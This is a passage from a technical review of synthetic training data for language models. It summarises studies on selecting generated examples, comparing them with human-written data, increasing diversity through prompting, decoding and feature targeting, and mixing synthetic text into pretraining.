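Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026), in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, compared how performance changes as generated or human-written training data is added. They used a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters to generate examples in 11 languages for classifying sentiment, topics and requests to a virtual assistant. They then fine-tuned a smaller multilingual model on either generated or human-written examples, in equal numbers, repeating each run 20 times. The two sources gave similar results up to about 100 examples. After that, performance kept rising with human-written data but began to level off with generated data. At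 400 examples, human-written data was ahead by up to 5 points in English and German and up to 10 in the other languages.

A subset of 100 synthetic examples could match 100 human-written ones without selection, while a larger subset fell behind. Pecher and colleagues attribute the levelling off to low diversity. They did nothing to make the generator's output more varied, so their experiment does not show how much a better selection from a larger pool would have helped.

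Some selection methods give better results than training on the full synthetic corpus. Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues (2026), in *Let Training Guide Selection*, used gradients from human-origin training data to judge which synthetic examples were useful as training went on. Their method discarded about 20 to 30% of the examples and improved results in image classification and in turning questions into database queries, which suggests that some of the discarded examples did harm. But these improvements are relative to training on the full synthetic pool, and they may close a large or a small part of the gap with a human-written baseline.

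### What the generator never wrote

Selection changes how much weight each kind of text has. Let p(x) be the share of kind x in human writing and q(x) its share in the synthetic corpus. Let ℓ(x) be the student's average loss on that kind. The student's loss on human writing can then be split into two parts:

Σ<sub>x</sub> p(x) ℓ(x) = Σ<sub>x: q(x)>0</sub> q(x) [p(x)/q(x)] ℓ(x) + Σ<sub>x: q(x)=0</sub> p(x) ℓ(x)

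In the first sum, p(x)/q(x) is the weight that would restore the human proportions. A developer can approximate it by keeping more texts of some kinds and fewer of others. The second sum covers kinds that are absent from the corpus, so reweighting cannot supply examples of them. A student may still handle these texts correctly by generalising from others.

Suppose that 60% of human reviews state an opinion plainly, 30% imply one and 10% are ironic. A synthetic corpus of 5,000 reviews contains 4,750 plain ones, 250 implied ones and no ironic ones. A developer could restore the human ratio of plain to implied opinions by keeping all 250 implied reviews and only 500 plain ones. This would discard 85% of the corpus, and the student would still have no ironic reviews to train on. The 250 implied reviews would also be no more varied than before.

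The formula is also optimistic because it treats a synthetic text as equivalent to a human text of the same kind. If the generator's implied opinions are easier to recognise than people's, matching the proportions of each kind of text will not remove that difference. The missing material has to be written by people or newly generated, for example with prompts that vary the style.

Selection works best when the main problem with the generated data is the proportion of each kind of example. For instance, Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, found that when prompts didn't specify whether a claim should be true, about 90% of the claims GPT-3.5 wrote for a fact-checking dataset were true, compared with 33 to 60% in the original datasets. They corrected this by specifying it in each prompt. Discarding surplus true claims from a larger generated corpus would also have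 corrected the imbalance.

### Synthetic and human data at equal size

*Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* compares subsets of synthetic and human-written data by training RoBERTa, a text model similar to BERT, on a whole dataset or a third of it. Several open models generated the synthetic labelled text, and each synthetic dataset was as large as the human one after near-duplicates were removed.

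They chose some of the thirds at random and others by measures of how the student had behaved in an earlier training run, such as correctness, which is how often it gave the right label. The table shows results for film reviews rated on a five-point scale (accuracy) and for emotions in tweets (Jaccard score, the overlap between predicted and correct labels). The ranges cover four generators with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

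| Training data | Ratings, synthetic | Ratings, human | Emotions, synthetic | Emotions, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 38.3–43.0 | 58.1 | 26.4–40.8 | 59.0 |
| Random third | 17.6–38.7 | 54.2 | 23.9–39.2 | 58.9 |
| Third with highest correctness | 35.5–42.4 | 59.3 | 22.8–49.0 | 60.6 |

On film ratings, even the best full synthetic dataset scored 15 points below the human one after near-duplicates were removed. A random third of the human data also beat every synthetic dataset three times its size. No synthetic third scored above 42.4, whichever measure was used to select it.

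Selection narrowed the gap substantially in one case. On emotions, training on the third of Qwen's dataset with the highest correctness gave a score of 49.0, compared with 40.8 for the whole dataset, which closed 45% of the gap with the full human dataset. But the same rule lowered the score for Olmo's dataset from 26.4 to 22.8, and the average gain across the four generators was about 2 points.

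The individual scores are noisy. Several students scored 17.6 on the film ratings and 20.0 on a second test, the scores a classifier would get by giving every review the same rating. One of these students had trained on a random third of the data, so part of the apparent advantage of selection over random choice comes from a failed training run.

These selection rules also choose examples by how well a student learns them, so the experiment does not test selection for diversity. A better selection might have closed more of the gap. Still, the study shows that a large gap can remain after a developer has removed the obvious repetition.

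The second test used reviews of businesses from Yelp. Six generators and four kinds of prompt gave 24 full synthetic datasets. Students trained on these datasets scored an average of 19.8 points below the human-written baseline on the original film ratings and 12.7 points below it on Yelp. Some of the advantage of human data on the film ratings probably comes from training and testing on text from the same source, but the rest carried over to Yelp.

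Label errors can make the gap much larger. In the same study, student models also learned to represent the grammatical structure of sentences as trees. Those trained on human data scored 93.2, while those trained on the best synthetic dataset scored 36.2. The generators often produced invalid trees, which the researchers repaired with simple rules. Selecting a diverse set of badly labelled examples would not correct their labels.

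### More diversity with a human baseline

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, varied the diversity of generated data and compared each version with a human-written dataset of the same size. For a question-answering task, they lowered diversity by replacing some generated questions with paraphrases of others. For five-sentence stories, they changed the number of topics in the prompts. Each task had seven diversity levels with about 30,000 examples per level, and the student models had between 124 million and 8 billion parameters.

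In the main experiment, the students' loss on human-written test examples fell as diversity rose, but never as low as it did with human-written training data. Low diversity could explain that gap for the generated questions, which were less varied than the human ones. But the generated stories were more varied than the human ones, measured by the share of distinct five-word sequences, and students trained on them still did worse than students trained on human-written stories.

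Zhu and colleagues suggest that the generated stories came from a distribution too different from that of the human ones. They estimated the distance between human and generated data at about 0.01 or less for questions and 2.5 to 3.0 for stories. That distance fits the gap between human and generated stories, but not the differences among the generated sets. As story diversity rose, the distance from human data grew from 2.45 to 3.02, yet the loss fell, so the added variety seems to have helped.

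Diversity helped less consistently in smaller experiments. On question answering, the smallest student model did worse as diversity rose, and the student with a billion parameters first improved and then got worse. A developer can't assume the most diverse subset is best for every student.

These experiments changed diversity during generation instead of selecting from a fixed corpus. They are still relevant to selection because replacing paraphrases with new questions removes the kind of redundancy that coverage methods are designed to detect. This change improved the student model, but it still performed worse than the baseline trained on human-written data.

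### Replacing the last of the human data

Ashok and May studied what happens when synthetic examples gradually replace human ones. They used eight datasets in which a model checks a claim or answers a question using a given passage. GPT-3.5 wrote a new claim or question about each passage, and they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mixtures of human and synthetic examples, all the same total size.

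On almost all the datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples with synthetic ones reduced performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% reduced it much more. When 125 of 5,000 training examples were human-written, performance was reliably better than with purely synthetic data. The pattern also appeared with other generator and student models, although results were noisier with 1,000 examples.

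Redundancy is unlikely to explain why the purely synthetic data gave worse results than the human-written data. On all four fact-checking datasets, the synthetic claims contained fewer duplicates than the human ones. In FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia articles, 5.5% of the synthetic claims were duplicates, against 20.3% of the human ones. Each synthetic claim was generated from a passage, which probably kept the generator from repeating itself. There was little repetition for a selection method to remove.

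The generated examples also copied more wording from the passages than the human ones did, and their questions were longer. People mostly asked about the beginning of a passage, whereas GPT-3.5 asked about more varied parts of it. This variety made the generated questions less like those in the test set.

A few human examples may help by showing the student such conventions. When Ashok and May tested students on a fact-checking dataset outside the training mixture, performance fell steadily as the synthetic share rose, and a small amount of human data had no special effect. They suggest that the large benefit depends on human examples from the same source as the test. The steady decline also shows that human data had some advantage beyond matching the test set.

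To express the value of human data in synthetic examples, they fitted performance y to the number of synthetic examples n:

y = a<sub>0</sub> + a<sub>1</sub> log n

If adding human examples raises performance to y\*, the number of synthetic examples needed to match it is exp((y\* − a<sub>0</sub>)/a<sub>1</sub>). This number is very large when the curve is flat. For example, if each doubling of the synthetic data adds one point, a gain of three points requires eight times as much.

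On WANLI, a set of sentence pairs for testing whether one follows from the other, adding 200 human examples improved performance as much as adding a median of about 16,900 synthetic ones. On FEVER the median was only 237, because performance had already levelled off. On a set of questions about children's stories, the average exceeded 280,000. Ashok and May interpret that figure as a sign that human data may allow a level of performance that synthetic data can't reach, rather than as a literal estimate. The WANLI comparison is unusual because GPT-3 drafted the "human" examples before people revised and labelled them.

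Human examples would be better value under the WANLI estimate as long as one cost less than about 85 synthetic ones. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, a human-labelled film review cost roughly 240 to 330 times as much as a generated one, but a human-labelled relation sentence cost only 18 to 36 times as much. These tasks differ from WANLI's, so the comparison is only illustrative, but it suggests that a few human examples could be better value than a larger synthetic pool for some tasks and worse for others.

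### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies compares a subset selected for diversity with human-written data of the same size. Such an experiment could use Ding and colleagues' film reviews and the SST2 data, with BERT as the student. For a corpus of 5,000 and subsets of 500, the main training sets would be:

| Training set | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Random synthetic subset | 500 | Baseline for selection |
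| Diverse synthetic subset | 500 | Effect of selecting for diversity |
| Full synthetic corpus | 5,000 | Cost or benefit of discarding data |
| Random human-written subset | 500 | Human-written baseline at equal size |
| Larger human-written set | 5,000 | Human-written baseline for the full corpus |

All the students would take the same human-written test, and the researchers would report the same measure for each. If S is a student's score, the share of the equal-size gap that selection closes is

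g = (S<sub>diverse</sub> − S<sub>random</sub>) / (S<sub>human</sub> − S<sub>random</sub>)

where all three students train on 500 examples. If the random subset scored 70, the diverse subset 73 and the human subset 85, selection would have closed a fifth of the gap. A subset that matched the full synthetic corpus could have almost any value of g, depending on how far the corpus itself fell short.

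Researchers would need to repeat the selection and training several times, and to try several subset sizes because Pecher and colleagues found that the gap grows with size. Every student should train for the same number of steps, so that those with more examples do not also get more training. With SST2's 1,821 test reviews, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about one point, small enough to detect a large reduction in a gap of 10 or 15 points.

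A second test set from another source would show how much of the human advantage comes from matching SST2. People could relabel the synthetic subsets to separate the effect of the text from that of its labels. The researchers should also select a diverse subset of the human reviews. If diversity improved the human subset as much as the synthetic one, selection would be useful for choosing training data in general, but it would not have brought synthetic text closer to human writing.

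## Generating more varied text

Selection can't add the kinds of text that a generator leaves out, so researchers have also tried to make the generator's output more varied by intervening at several points in the process.

| Intervention | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature or logit suppression | The probabilities of individual tokens | More texts that don't fit their labels |
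| Drafting with a base model | The distribution that drafts come from | A second model has to repair the drafts |
| Seeds, topics, personas and styles | The prompt | Someone has to supply or invent them |
| Memory across calls | What the generator avoids repeating | Longer prompts and discarded text |
| Targeting missing features | Which gaps the new text fills | A reference corpus and access to a model's activations |

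A higher diversity score alone doesn't show that an intervention worked, because most scores also rise when the generator produces off-topic or mislabeled text, such as praise labeled "negative".

### Changing the token probabilities

Logit suppression lowers the scores of tokens that the generator has already used often. *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy* (Chung, Kamar and Amershi, 2023) compared it with a higher temperature on eight classification tasks, including film reviews, clickbait headlines and requests to a chatbot. GPT-3 generated about 5,600 examples for most tasks, and BERT was trained on them.

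After each call to GPT-3, the researchers counted the tokens it had written so far and penalised the 100 most frequent. Each token's penalty was 7.5 times the percentage of the text it made up, capped at 7.5. If "captivating" made up 0.2% of the tokens, its score would fall by 1.5, which multiplies its weight by e<sup>−1.5</sup>, or 0.22. In the earlier example of words following "The plot is", the probability of "captivating" would drop from 0.6 to 0.25, and that of "clever" would rise from 0.3 to 0.56. The penalty ignores meaning, so a generator that can hardly use its usual words of praise may fail to write a positive review when asked for one.

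Both methods increased diversity and reduced label accuracy, the share of texts that fitted the label in the prompt. Logit suppression had the larger effect on both measures. Each method alone improved the student, but adding logit suppression to a temperature of 1.3 improved it little further.

Chung and colleagues then replaced the wrong labels, which raised the accuracy of student models trained on the most diversified data by 14.4 percentage points. Combining high temperature with logit suppression had improved accuracy over a low temperature alone by 9.4 points with the original labels. The improvement grew to 17.8 points with corrected labels, so the wrong labels had removed nearly half the benefit of the extra variety.

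A simple calculation shows how errors can outweigh diversity. If a share e of the labels in a two-way task are wrong at random, and each text gives only weak evidence, n texts are worth about

n<sub>eff</sub> = n(1 − 2e)²

correctly labelled ones. A corpus with 2,500 distinct reviews and 5% wrong labels is worth about 2,025. One with 4,000 distinct reviews and 20% wrong labels is worth only 1,440, although correcting its labels would make it the better corpus.

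The 14.4-point gain is probably close to the most that relabelling could achieve in these tasks. The corrected labels came from classifiers trained on human-labelled data, except for film reviews, where GPT-3 supplied them. A developer without such data would have to pay people to check the labels, but checking a sample may be enough. When the researchers corrected 180 examples and trained simple classifiers on them to relabel the rest, the student models classified the test texts better than GPT-3 did.

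Removing irrelevant text was less useful. Chung and colleagues trained a filter to discard texts that were off the subject or fitted none of the labels, but it did not consistently improve accuracy. Such texts were often rare, making up less than 4% of a 360-text sample in seven of the eight tasks. In the eighth, which was about emotions in tweets, they made up 21%. The researchers suggest that the filter may also have removed useful borderline cases.

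### Drafting with a base model

*BARE* (Base-Refine) gets its variety from a base model, which writes drafts that a post-trained model corrects one at a time. The base model is given only three human-written examples. In one draft, 45 pupils were going on a trip in buses that held 23 each. The base model's answer was one bus, with the other 22 pupils in the school's van. The post-trained model rewrote the question to rule out other vehicles and changed the answer to two buses.

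The researchers generated 1,000 school maths problems with each of the base and post-trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The average cosine similarity between problems was 0.313 for the base version and 0.421 for the post-trained version, even though the base version used a lower temperature. The whole distribution of similarities was lower for the base version, and correcting the drafts hardly changed the distribution.

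They then fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion parameters on 1,000 problems from each source and tested it on 500 problems from GSM8K.

| Training problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 21.8% |
| Post-trained Llama | 17.8% |
| Base Llama | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.4% |
| GSM8K's human-written training set | 26.6% |
| Post-trained Llama drafts, corrected by the same model | 25.4% |
| Base Llama drafts, corrected by post-trained Llama | 29.8% |
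| Post-trained Llama drafts, corrected by GPT-4o | 30.8% |
| Base Llama drafts, corrected by GPT-4o | 35.8% |

(*BARE* also gives the 29.8% result as 32.8% in one place.)

Correction contributed more to these gains than the base model did. When the post-trained Llama corrected its own problems, accuracy rose by 7.6 points, from 17.8% to 25.4%. Starting from base-model drafts added another 4.4 points, or 5.0 points when GPT-4o was the corrector.

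The best synthetic set beat the human-written one by 9.2 points. With 500 test problems, each score has a standard error of about two points, so this lead is unlikely to be chance, but the 3.2-point lead of the all-Llama version could be. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because GPT-4o also rewrote the solutions, and the student may have learned more from its explanations than from those in the human-written set.

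The advantage of base-model drafts also depends on how many human examples the developer has. When the researchers drew the three examples in each prompt from a larger collection, the post-trained model caught up with the base model once the collection reached about 100 problems. A base model can therefore make up for a shortage of varied examples, but it adds little when the developer already has them.

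### Seeds, topics, personas and styles

Most developers vary the prompt instead of changing the generator. A prompt can include a seed, which is an existing text for the generator to build on, or it can specify a topic, a persona (an imagined writer) or a style. If a is one of these attributes, the corpus has the distribution

q(y) = Σ<sub>a</sub> p(a) q(y|a)

where p(a) is the share of prompts that use a, and q(y|a) is the probability that the generator then writes text y. The developer controls p(a) and could, for instance, request irony in a tenth of the prompts. This helps only if the generator's output changes with the attribute in a way that matters for the task.

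Personas don't always meet this condition. In *BARE*, asking GPT-4o to write maths problems as different personas lowered the average similarity of the problems from 0.427 to 0.308, slightly below the base Llama's. But the student's accuracy rose only from about 22% to 24%, which could be chance. The problems varied mostly in decorative details rather than in their mathematics. In tests of 100 questions each, personas raised accuracy on general knowledge from 40% to 52% but lowered it on medical research from 71% to 62%.

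Varying the style of generated text can matter more than varying its subject. *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues, 2026) examines intent classification, in which a program decides what a chatbot user wants, such as to change a booking. GPT-4.1-mini wrote whole dialogues from definitions of the intents, without any human-labelled examples. Topic attributes set details such as the destination or the number of travellers. Style attributes described a user who writes in slang, types only keywords or gives blunt commands. Another model then checked each user message, and the researchers discarded any that it assigned to a different intent.

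A Llama classifier trained on the synthetic dialogues reached 76.5% accuracy on a travel company's own dialogues, compared with 84.3% for one trained on human-labelled dialogues. On a public dataset, the figures were 81.7% and 87.5%. The classifiers trained on synthetic data thus reached 90.7% and 93.3% of the accuracy of those trained on human-labelled data, but made about one and a half times as many mistakes.

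To compare the attributes, the researchers generated 1,000 dialogues with each combination. The table shows accuracy for the Llama classifier and a smaller one based on RoBERTa.

| Attributes in the prompt | Llama, company | Llama, public | RoBERTa, company | RoBERTa, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 74.8% | 63.4% | 79.5% |
| Topic | 71.5% | 76.6% | 59.5% | 76.4% |
| Style | 75.1% | 78.1% | 66.2% | 81.3% |
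| Topic and style | 72.2% | 77.4% | 67.1% | 78.5% |

Varying only the style gave higher accuracy than varying only the topic in all four columns, and varying both gave lower accuracy than style alone in three. This may be specific to the task. A request to change a booking expresses the same intent whatever the destination, so the classifier learns little from varied destinations. Topics would presumably matter much more in a corpus meant to teach facts.

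Abbasiantaeb and colleagues think that varied styles stop the classifier from using the generator's style as a shortcut. They tested for this shortcut by training a classifier on synthetic examples of two intents and human-written examples of all the others. Its average F1 on the two synthetic intents was 0.38, compared with 0.84 when every intent had synthetic examples. The classifier had apparently learned that messages in the generator's style belonged to those two intents, so it failed to recognise the same intents in messages from real users. A developer who uses synthetic text only for rare categories risks the same failure.

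The researchers also trained other models to rewrite finished messages in a more human style. Specifying the style in the original prompt worked better in three of four comparisons. Rewriting can also make the labels wrong, and one rewriting model changed the intent of 7.4% of the messages.

### The number of seeds

Using too few seeds also limits variety. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* by making seven versions of GSM8K's training set, all of similar size. GPT-4.1 rewrote seed problems, keeping their structure but changing the names and settings, and GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions. The smallest set of seeds was 0.1% of the original problems, or about seven, with 999 rewrites of each. The largest was 10%, with nine rewrites of each.

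The researchers also developed a pair of scores that compare a corpus with a reference corpus. Let N be the average distance from a text in the corpus to the nearest reference text, using embeddings. Let W be the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the texts would have to move to reproduce the whole reference distribution. Let κ be the average distance between two random reference texts. Then

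fidelity = exp(−N/κ)

diversity = exp(−(W − N)/κ)

Fidelity is high if every text resembles something in the reference. Diversity is high if the texts also occur in the right proportions.

If a reference corpus is half positive and half negative reviews, with a distance of 1 between the two kinds and 0 within each, κ is 0.5. A corpus with the same two kinds of review, but 90% positive, has a fidelity of 1 because every review matches one in the reference. However, 40% of its reviews would have to change kind to match the reference proportions, so W is 0.4 and diversity is 0.45. A corpus with the right proportions in which every review is 0.2 away from its nearest match has a diversity of 1 and a fidelity of 0.67. Random noise would lower fidelity, whereas it raises the Vendi score.

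Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on each of the seven versions. Accuracy on GSM8K's test problems correlated strongly with the diversity score (0.973). The correlation with fidelity was −0.670 and not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that fidelity doesn't matter, because they made all seven versions in the same way and expected their fidelity to be similar.

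The same model did better after training on one rewrite of every original problem than after training on the originals, and so did a model with 3 billion parameters. As in *BARE*, stronger models wrote the solutions, so this gain may not come from diversity. The method also used every human-written problem as a seed, so it still needed a human-written dataset.

These results are compatible with *BARE*'s finding that about 100 seeds were enough for the post-trained model to catch up. *BARE* combined three random seeds in each prompt and requested a new problem, whereas Wang and colleagues requested a close structural copy of a single seed, which makes the variety of the corpus depend much more on the number of seeds.

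### Memory across calls

A developer can also tell the generator what it has already written, as Viswanathan and colleagues did by including earlier outputs in each prompt. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, keep a permanent record of accepted texts and use it both to filter new ones and to write the next prompt. Each round has three steps:

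1. Ask for five ideas and, for each, the probability that another language model would propose the same one. Discard ideas with a probability of 0.10 or more. This adapts verbalized sampling.
2. Compute an embedding for each remaining idea and discard any whose cosine similarity to a stored idea is above 0.85. Store the rest.
3. Write the next prompt. It lists the ten latest ideas, five from overcrowded areas and the number of ideas in each category. It also includes one of four rotating instructions, such as to fill rare categories or to work under an extreme constraint.

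Lingo and Chhajer made 200 calls for each of three subjects and measured the share of ideas from the last 50 calls that nearly duplicated ideas from the first 50. With ordinary prompting, the share was 34% for exam questions, 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging. With their method, it was zero for all three subjects.

The zero result largely follows from the method's design, since the filter and the test used the same embeddings and threshold. Discarding near-duplicates without changing the prompts also gave zero. Clustering the packaging ideas with a different embedding model provides better evidence. The full method produced 17 or 18 clusters in each of three runs, while ordinary prompting produced 2, 14 and 17. Filtering alone produced 9 in a single run. But when smaller clusters were allowed, ordinary prompting produced more clusters than the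 full method.

The method costs only about 50 cents per 1,000 candidate ideas. With Claude Haiku 4.5, changing the prompt reduced the share of candidates rejected by the similarity filter from 30.1% to 11.0%.

The benefit for training is unclear. Lingo and Chhajer trained classifiers to predict the category that the generator had assigned to each idea, using the same number of categories for each method. On packaging, F1 was 19.3% with the full method and 17.1% with ordinary prompting. On exam questions, it was 12.7% with the full method and 83.8% with ordinary prompting, partly because only 54 training examples remained after filtering and removing small categories. Raising the similarity threshold to 0.90 left 164 examples, and F1 rose to 44.9%. But they tested each classifier on text from its own corpus. Repetition makes such a test easier, so the scores don't show which corpus would better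 prepare a classifier for human-written text.

The probability filter also suits brainstorming better than training. When Lingo and Chhajer applied it to 1,000 ideas from ordinary prompting, it rejected 852, though 826 of those were not near-duplicates of earlier ideas. Removing the obvious ideas may improve a list of product ideas, but filtering a shop chatbot's training data the same way could remove customer messages such as "Where is my order?"

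### Targeting missing features

Embeddings show that two texts differ, but not whether the difference matters to a model that trains on them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, look for gaps in a model's activations instead. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. For an activation vector x, it computes feature values z and a reconstruction x̂, and training minimises

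‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖<sub>1</sub>

The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate. The second, with weight λ, keeps most features at zero. Many features then correspond to recognisable patterns in text, and a language model can describe them and judge which are relevant to a task.

The researchers run this on a large reference corpus for the task. Feature activation coverage is the number of relevant features that the developer's corpus activates divided by the number that the reference corpus activates. If the reference corpus activates 400 relevant features and the developer's corpus activates 300 of them, coverage is 75%, and the developer can generate new text aimed at activating the other 100.

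For each missing feature, the generator writes a few texts from the feature's description. The researchers pick one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, and put them in a new prompt as a good and a bad example. They keep only the resulting texts that activate the feature strongly enough. This checks that the intended pattern is present, since a prompt that asks for irony, for example, may not produce it.

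Coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with the student's performance. With only 2,000 synthetic examples, the method achieved a win rate comparable to Magpie's with 300,000 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a model judges answers to instructions. Far fewer generated examples can therefore be enough for that test, but because Magpie is also synthetic, the result doesn't show that they can replace human-written data. The method also needs a reference corpus and an autoencoder, and the 2,000 examples don't include the candidates that the filter rejects.

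Coverage measures only whether a feature occurs, so a corpus with one ironic review can score as well as one with 500. Coverage can show which kinds of text are missing, but not how common each kind should be.

Li and colleagues' theory also suggests that undirected variety can increase the student's error. It limits that error to the sum of the distance between the synthetic and target distributions and a sampling error, whose own upper limit grows with the entropy of the synthetic data. Text that fills a gap can reduce the first term by more than it raises the second, but other variety only raises the second. Because these are upper limits, they don't show how much undirected variety increases the error in practice.

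### When more diversity hurts

Zhu and colleagues, whose generated stories were more varied than human ones but less useful for training, also tested adding generated text to human-written data. They started with 2,204 human-written question-answer pairs. Adding generated pairs improved the students at first, but the one-billion-parameter student got worse when generated pairs reached about 80% of the data. For that student in particular, less varied generated pairs helped more than highly varied ones.

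On stories, the student models got steadily worse as the researchers added generated examples to 2,000 human-written ones. The first additions made the training set more diverse but also moved it further from the distribution of human-written text.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that moderately diverse generated text helps when labelled data is scarce and the generated text has a similar distribution to human text, whereas highly diverse text does harm. Their results support the claim of benefit better than the claim of harm, because the harm appeared mainly with questions and smaller student models. The more diverse question sets also tended to have longer answers, so diversity may not be the only cause of the harm.

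With the total amount of data fixed, replacing even 10% of the human examples with generated ones raised the loss on both tasks. Ashok and May found only small declines when they replaced up to 90%, but they measured the students' task performance instead of loss. Loss also rises when a student predicts the wrong length or phrasing, even if its answers are correct.

Correcting labels would not have solved the problem with the stories, because they had no labels. The generated stories also differed in length from the human ones, even though the prompt asked the generator to match a sample. A fidelity score that used human stories as the reference might have revealed such a mismatch before training. The synthetic reference that Wang and colleagues used for maths problems would be much less likely to reveal it, because they chose that reference to exclude stylistic differences between the generator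 and people.

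## Synthetic text in large-scale pretraining

Developers can usually mix synthetic and human-written text in pretraining, so researchers have asked which kinds of synthetic text to add, and how much.

### Topics, styles and personas

Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled study, *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*. They trained models of 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 34 billion tokens of real web text, code and maths, plus different sets of synthetic text. GPT-4 extracted 620,000 topics from Wikipedia pages, and GPT-4o wrote textbook-style passages about them. The researchers tested each model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks after pretraining and again after fine-tuning on instructions.

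To measure diversity, they devised the LLM cluster score. A language model reads small random samples of the corpus and draws up criteria for telling its texts apart, such as subject or narrative structure. It then sorts ten random texts into clusters by these criteria and checks that each cluster makes sense. The score averages the results of N rounds:

D = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> C<sub>i</sub>/S<sub>i</sub>

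where C<sub>i</sub> is the number of clusters in round i and S<sub>i</sub> is the number of texts per cluster. Five clusters of two texts score 2.5, and ten clusters of one text score 10. Chen and colleagues used 5,000 rounds. One corpus scored 3.99, which corresponds to between six and seven clusters per round. The same corpus scored only 3.13 with 20 texts per round, so scores are comparable only when the settings match.

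In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote 10, 20 or 30 passages on each of 100,000 or 300,000 topics. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Model | 100,000 topics, 10 texts | 20 texts | 30 texts | 300,000 topics, 10 texts | 20 texts | 30 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 50.12 | 50.26 | 50.50 | 50.65 | 51.28 | 51.05 |
| 350 million, fine-tuned | 51.43 | 51.83 | 51.96 | 52.38 | 53.04 | 52.62 |
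| 1.4 billion | 54.86 | 55.02 | 55.06 | 55.30 | 55.81 | 55.24 |
| 1.4 billion, fine-tuned | 57.57 | 58.19 | 58.20 | 58.03 | 58.65 | 58.16 |

More topics gave higher accuracy in nearly every comparison. With 300,000 topics, accuracy peaked at 20 texts per topic, and Chen and colleagues suggest that further texts were redundant. Redundancy should set in at least as early with 100,000 topics, but accuracy was highest there at 30 texts per topic.

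These differences are small, and some of the figures look unreliable. For the smaller model with 300,000 topics, the results for 10 and 20 texts are identical to two decimal places on five of the eight benchmarks. Two separately trained models would hardly ever match so closely, so the published table probably contains an error. The researchers also weighted every set as if it had 4.5 billion tokens, although the smallest had 0.58 billion and the largest 4.43 billion, so the models saw each text in the smallest set nearly eight times as often as each text in the largest.

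The cluster score also rose and then fell as the number of texts per topic grew, but repetition within topics can hardly explain the fall. With 100,000 topics, two random texts have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of sharing a topic. The ten texts in a round form 45 pairs, so only about two of the 5,000 rounds would contain a pair on the same topic. The fall must be due to some other difference between the corpora or to chance variation.

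Changing the prompt had a larger effect. Chen and colleagues began with prompts that gave only a topic and its keywords. They then added four styles, including blog posts and how-to guides. Finally, they added a persona for the intended reader, which GPT-4o picked from a random selection. The table compares the resulting corpora with real text alone and with the first version of Cosmopedia, an open corpus of synthetic textbooks.

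| Training data | 350 million | 350 million, fine-tuned | 1.4 billion | 1.4 billion, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text only | 48.94 | 50.00 | 54.76 | 57.16 |
| Cosmopedia | 51.61 | 52.64 | 56.25 | 59.46 |
| Topic | 51.40 | 53.03 | 56.15 | 59.88 |
| Topic and style | 51.81 | 53.37 | 56.74 | 60.97 |
| Topic, style and persona | 51.92 | 54.29 | 57.82 | 61.32 |
| Several topics, style and persona | 51.74 | 54.06 | 56.99 | 60.59 |

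Adding styles and personas together raised the topic-only results by 0.5 to 1.7 points. Giving GPT-4o several topics to combine lowered both accuracy and the cluster score. Personas may have helped more here than with the maths problems in *BARE* because an explanation for a child has to differ from one for an engineer in more than decorative details.

Every synthetic corpus improved on real text alone, but this does not show that synthetic text is better than human text. The larger model trained on 150 billion tokens, so training on the 34 billion real tokens alone took more than four passes through them. Adding any new text would have reduced that repetition. A fairer baseline would have added an equal amount of new human text.

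The choice of generator made less difference. The smaller model scored 51.61 with text from GPT-4o and 51.23 with text from GPT-3.5. After fine-tuning, it scored 52.85 and 52.36. Combining text from four generators gave slightly higher scores than using GPT-4o's alone, 51.72 before fine-tuning and 53.02 after.

Chen and colleagues also varied the weight of 12.9 billion synthetic tokens in the smaller model's training. Accuracy generally rose until the tokens were weighted as if there were 20 billion of them, or 37% of the mix, and fell markedly when they made up more than half. But weighting them as 34 billion or 50 billion means showing each text 2.6 or 3.9 times as often as its size warrants, so the experiment can't separate the effect of too much synthetic text from that of repeating it.

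Across the experiments, corpora with higher cluster scores tended to produce more accurate models. The corpora also differed in their prompts, generators and number of distinct tokens, so this correlation does not establish cause. GPT-4o's passages, for instance, may be more accurate than GPT-3.5's as well as more varied.

### Rephrased web pages and synthetic textbooks

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* compares kinds of synthetic text on a larger scale. The researchers, most of them at Meta, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrote web pages in clear, Wikipedia-like English or as questions and answers. It also wrote textbook chapters from keywords taken from web pages. The researchers measured loss on 15 collections of ordinary English text.

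Rephrased pages alone were no better than the original web pages, and textbooks alone were notably worse. Mixing in web text helped in every case. With a large enough training budget, a mix of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text needed 5 to 10 times less training than web text alone to reach the same loss. Mixes with one-third and two-thirds rephrased text gave similar results. The share mattered more for textbooks, where a mix with one-third overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens but one with two-thirds stayed behind.

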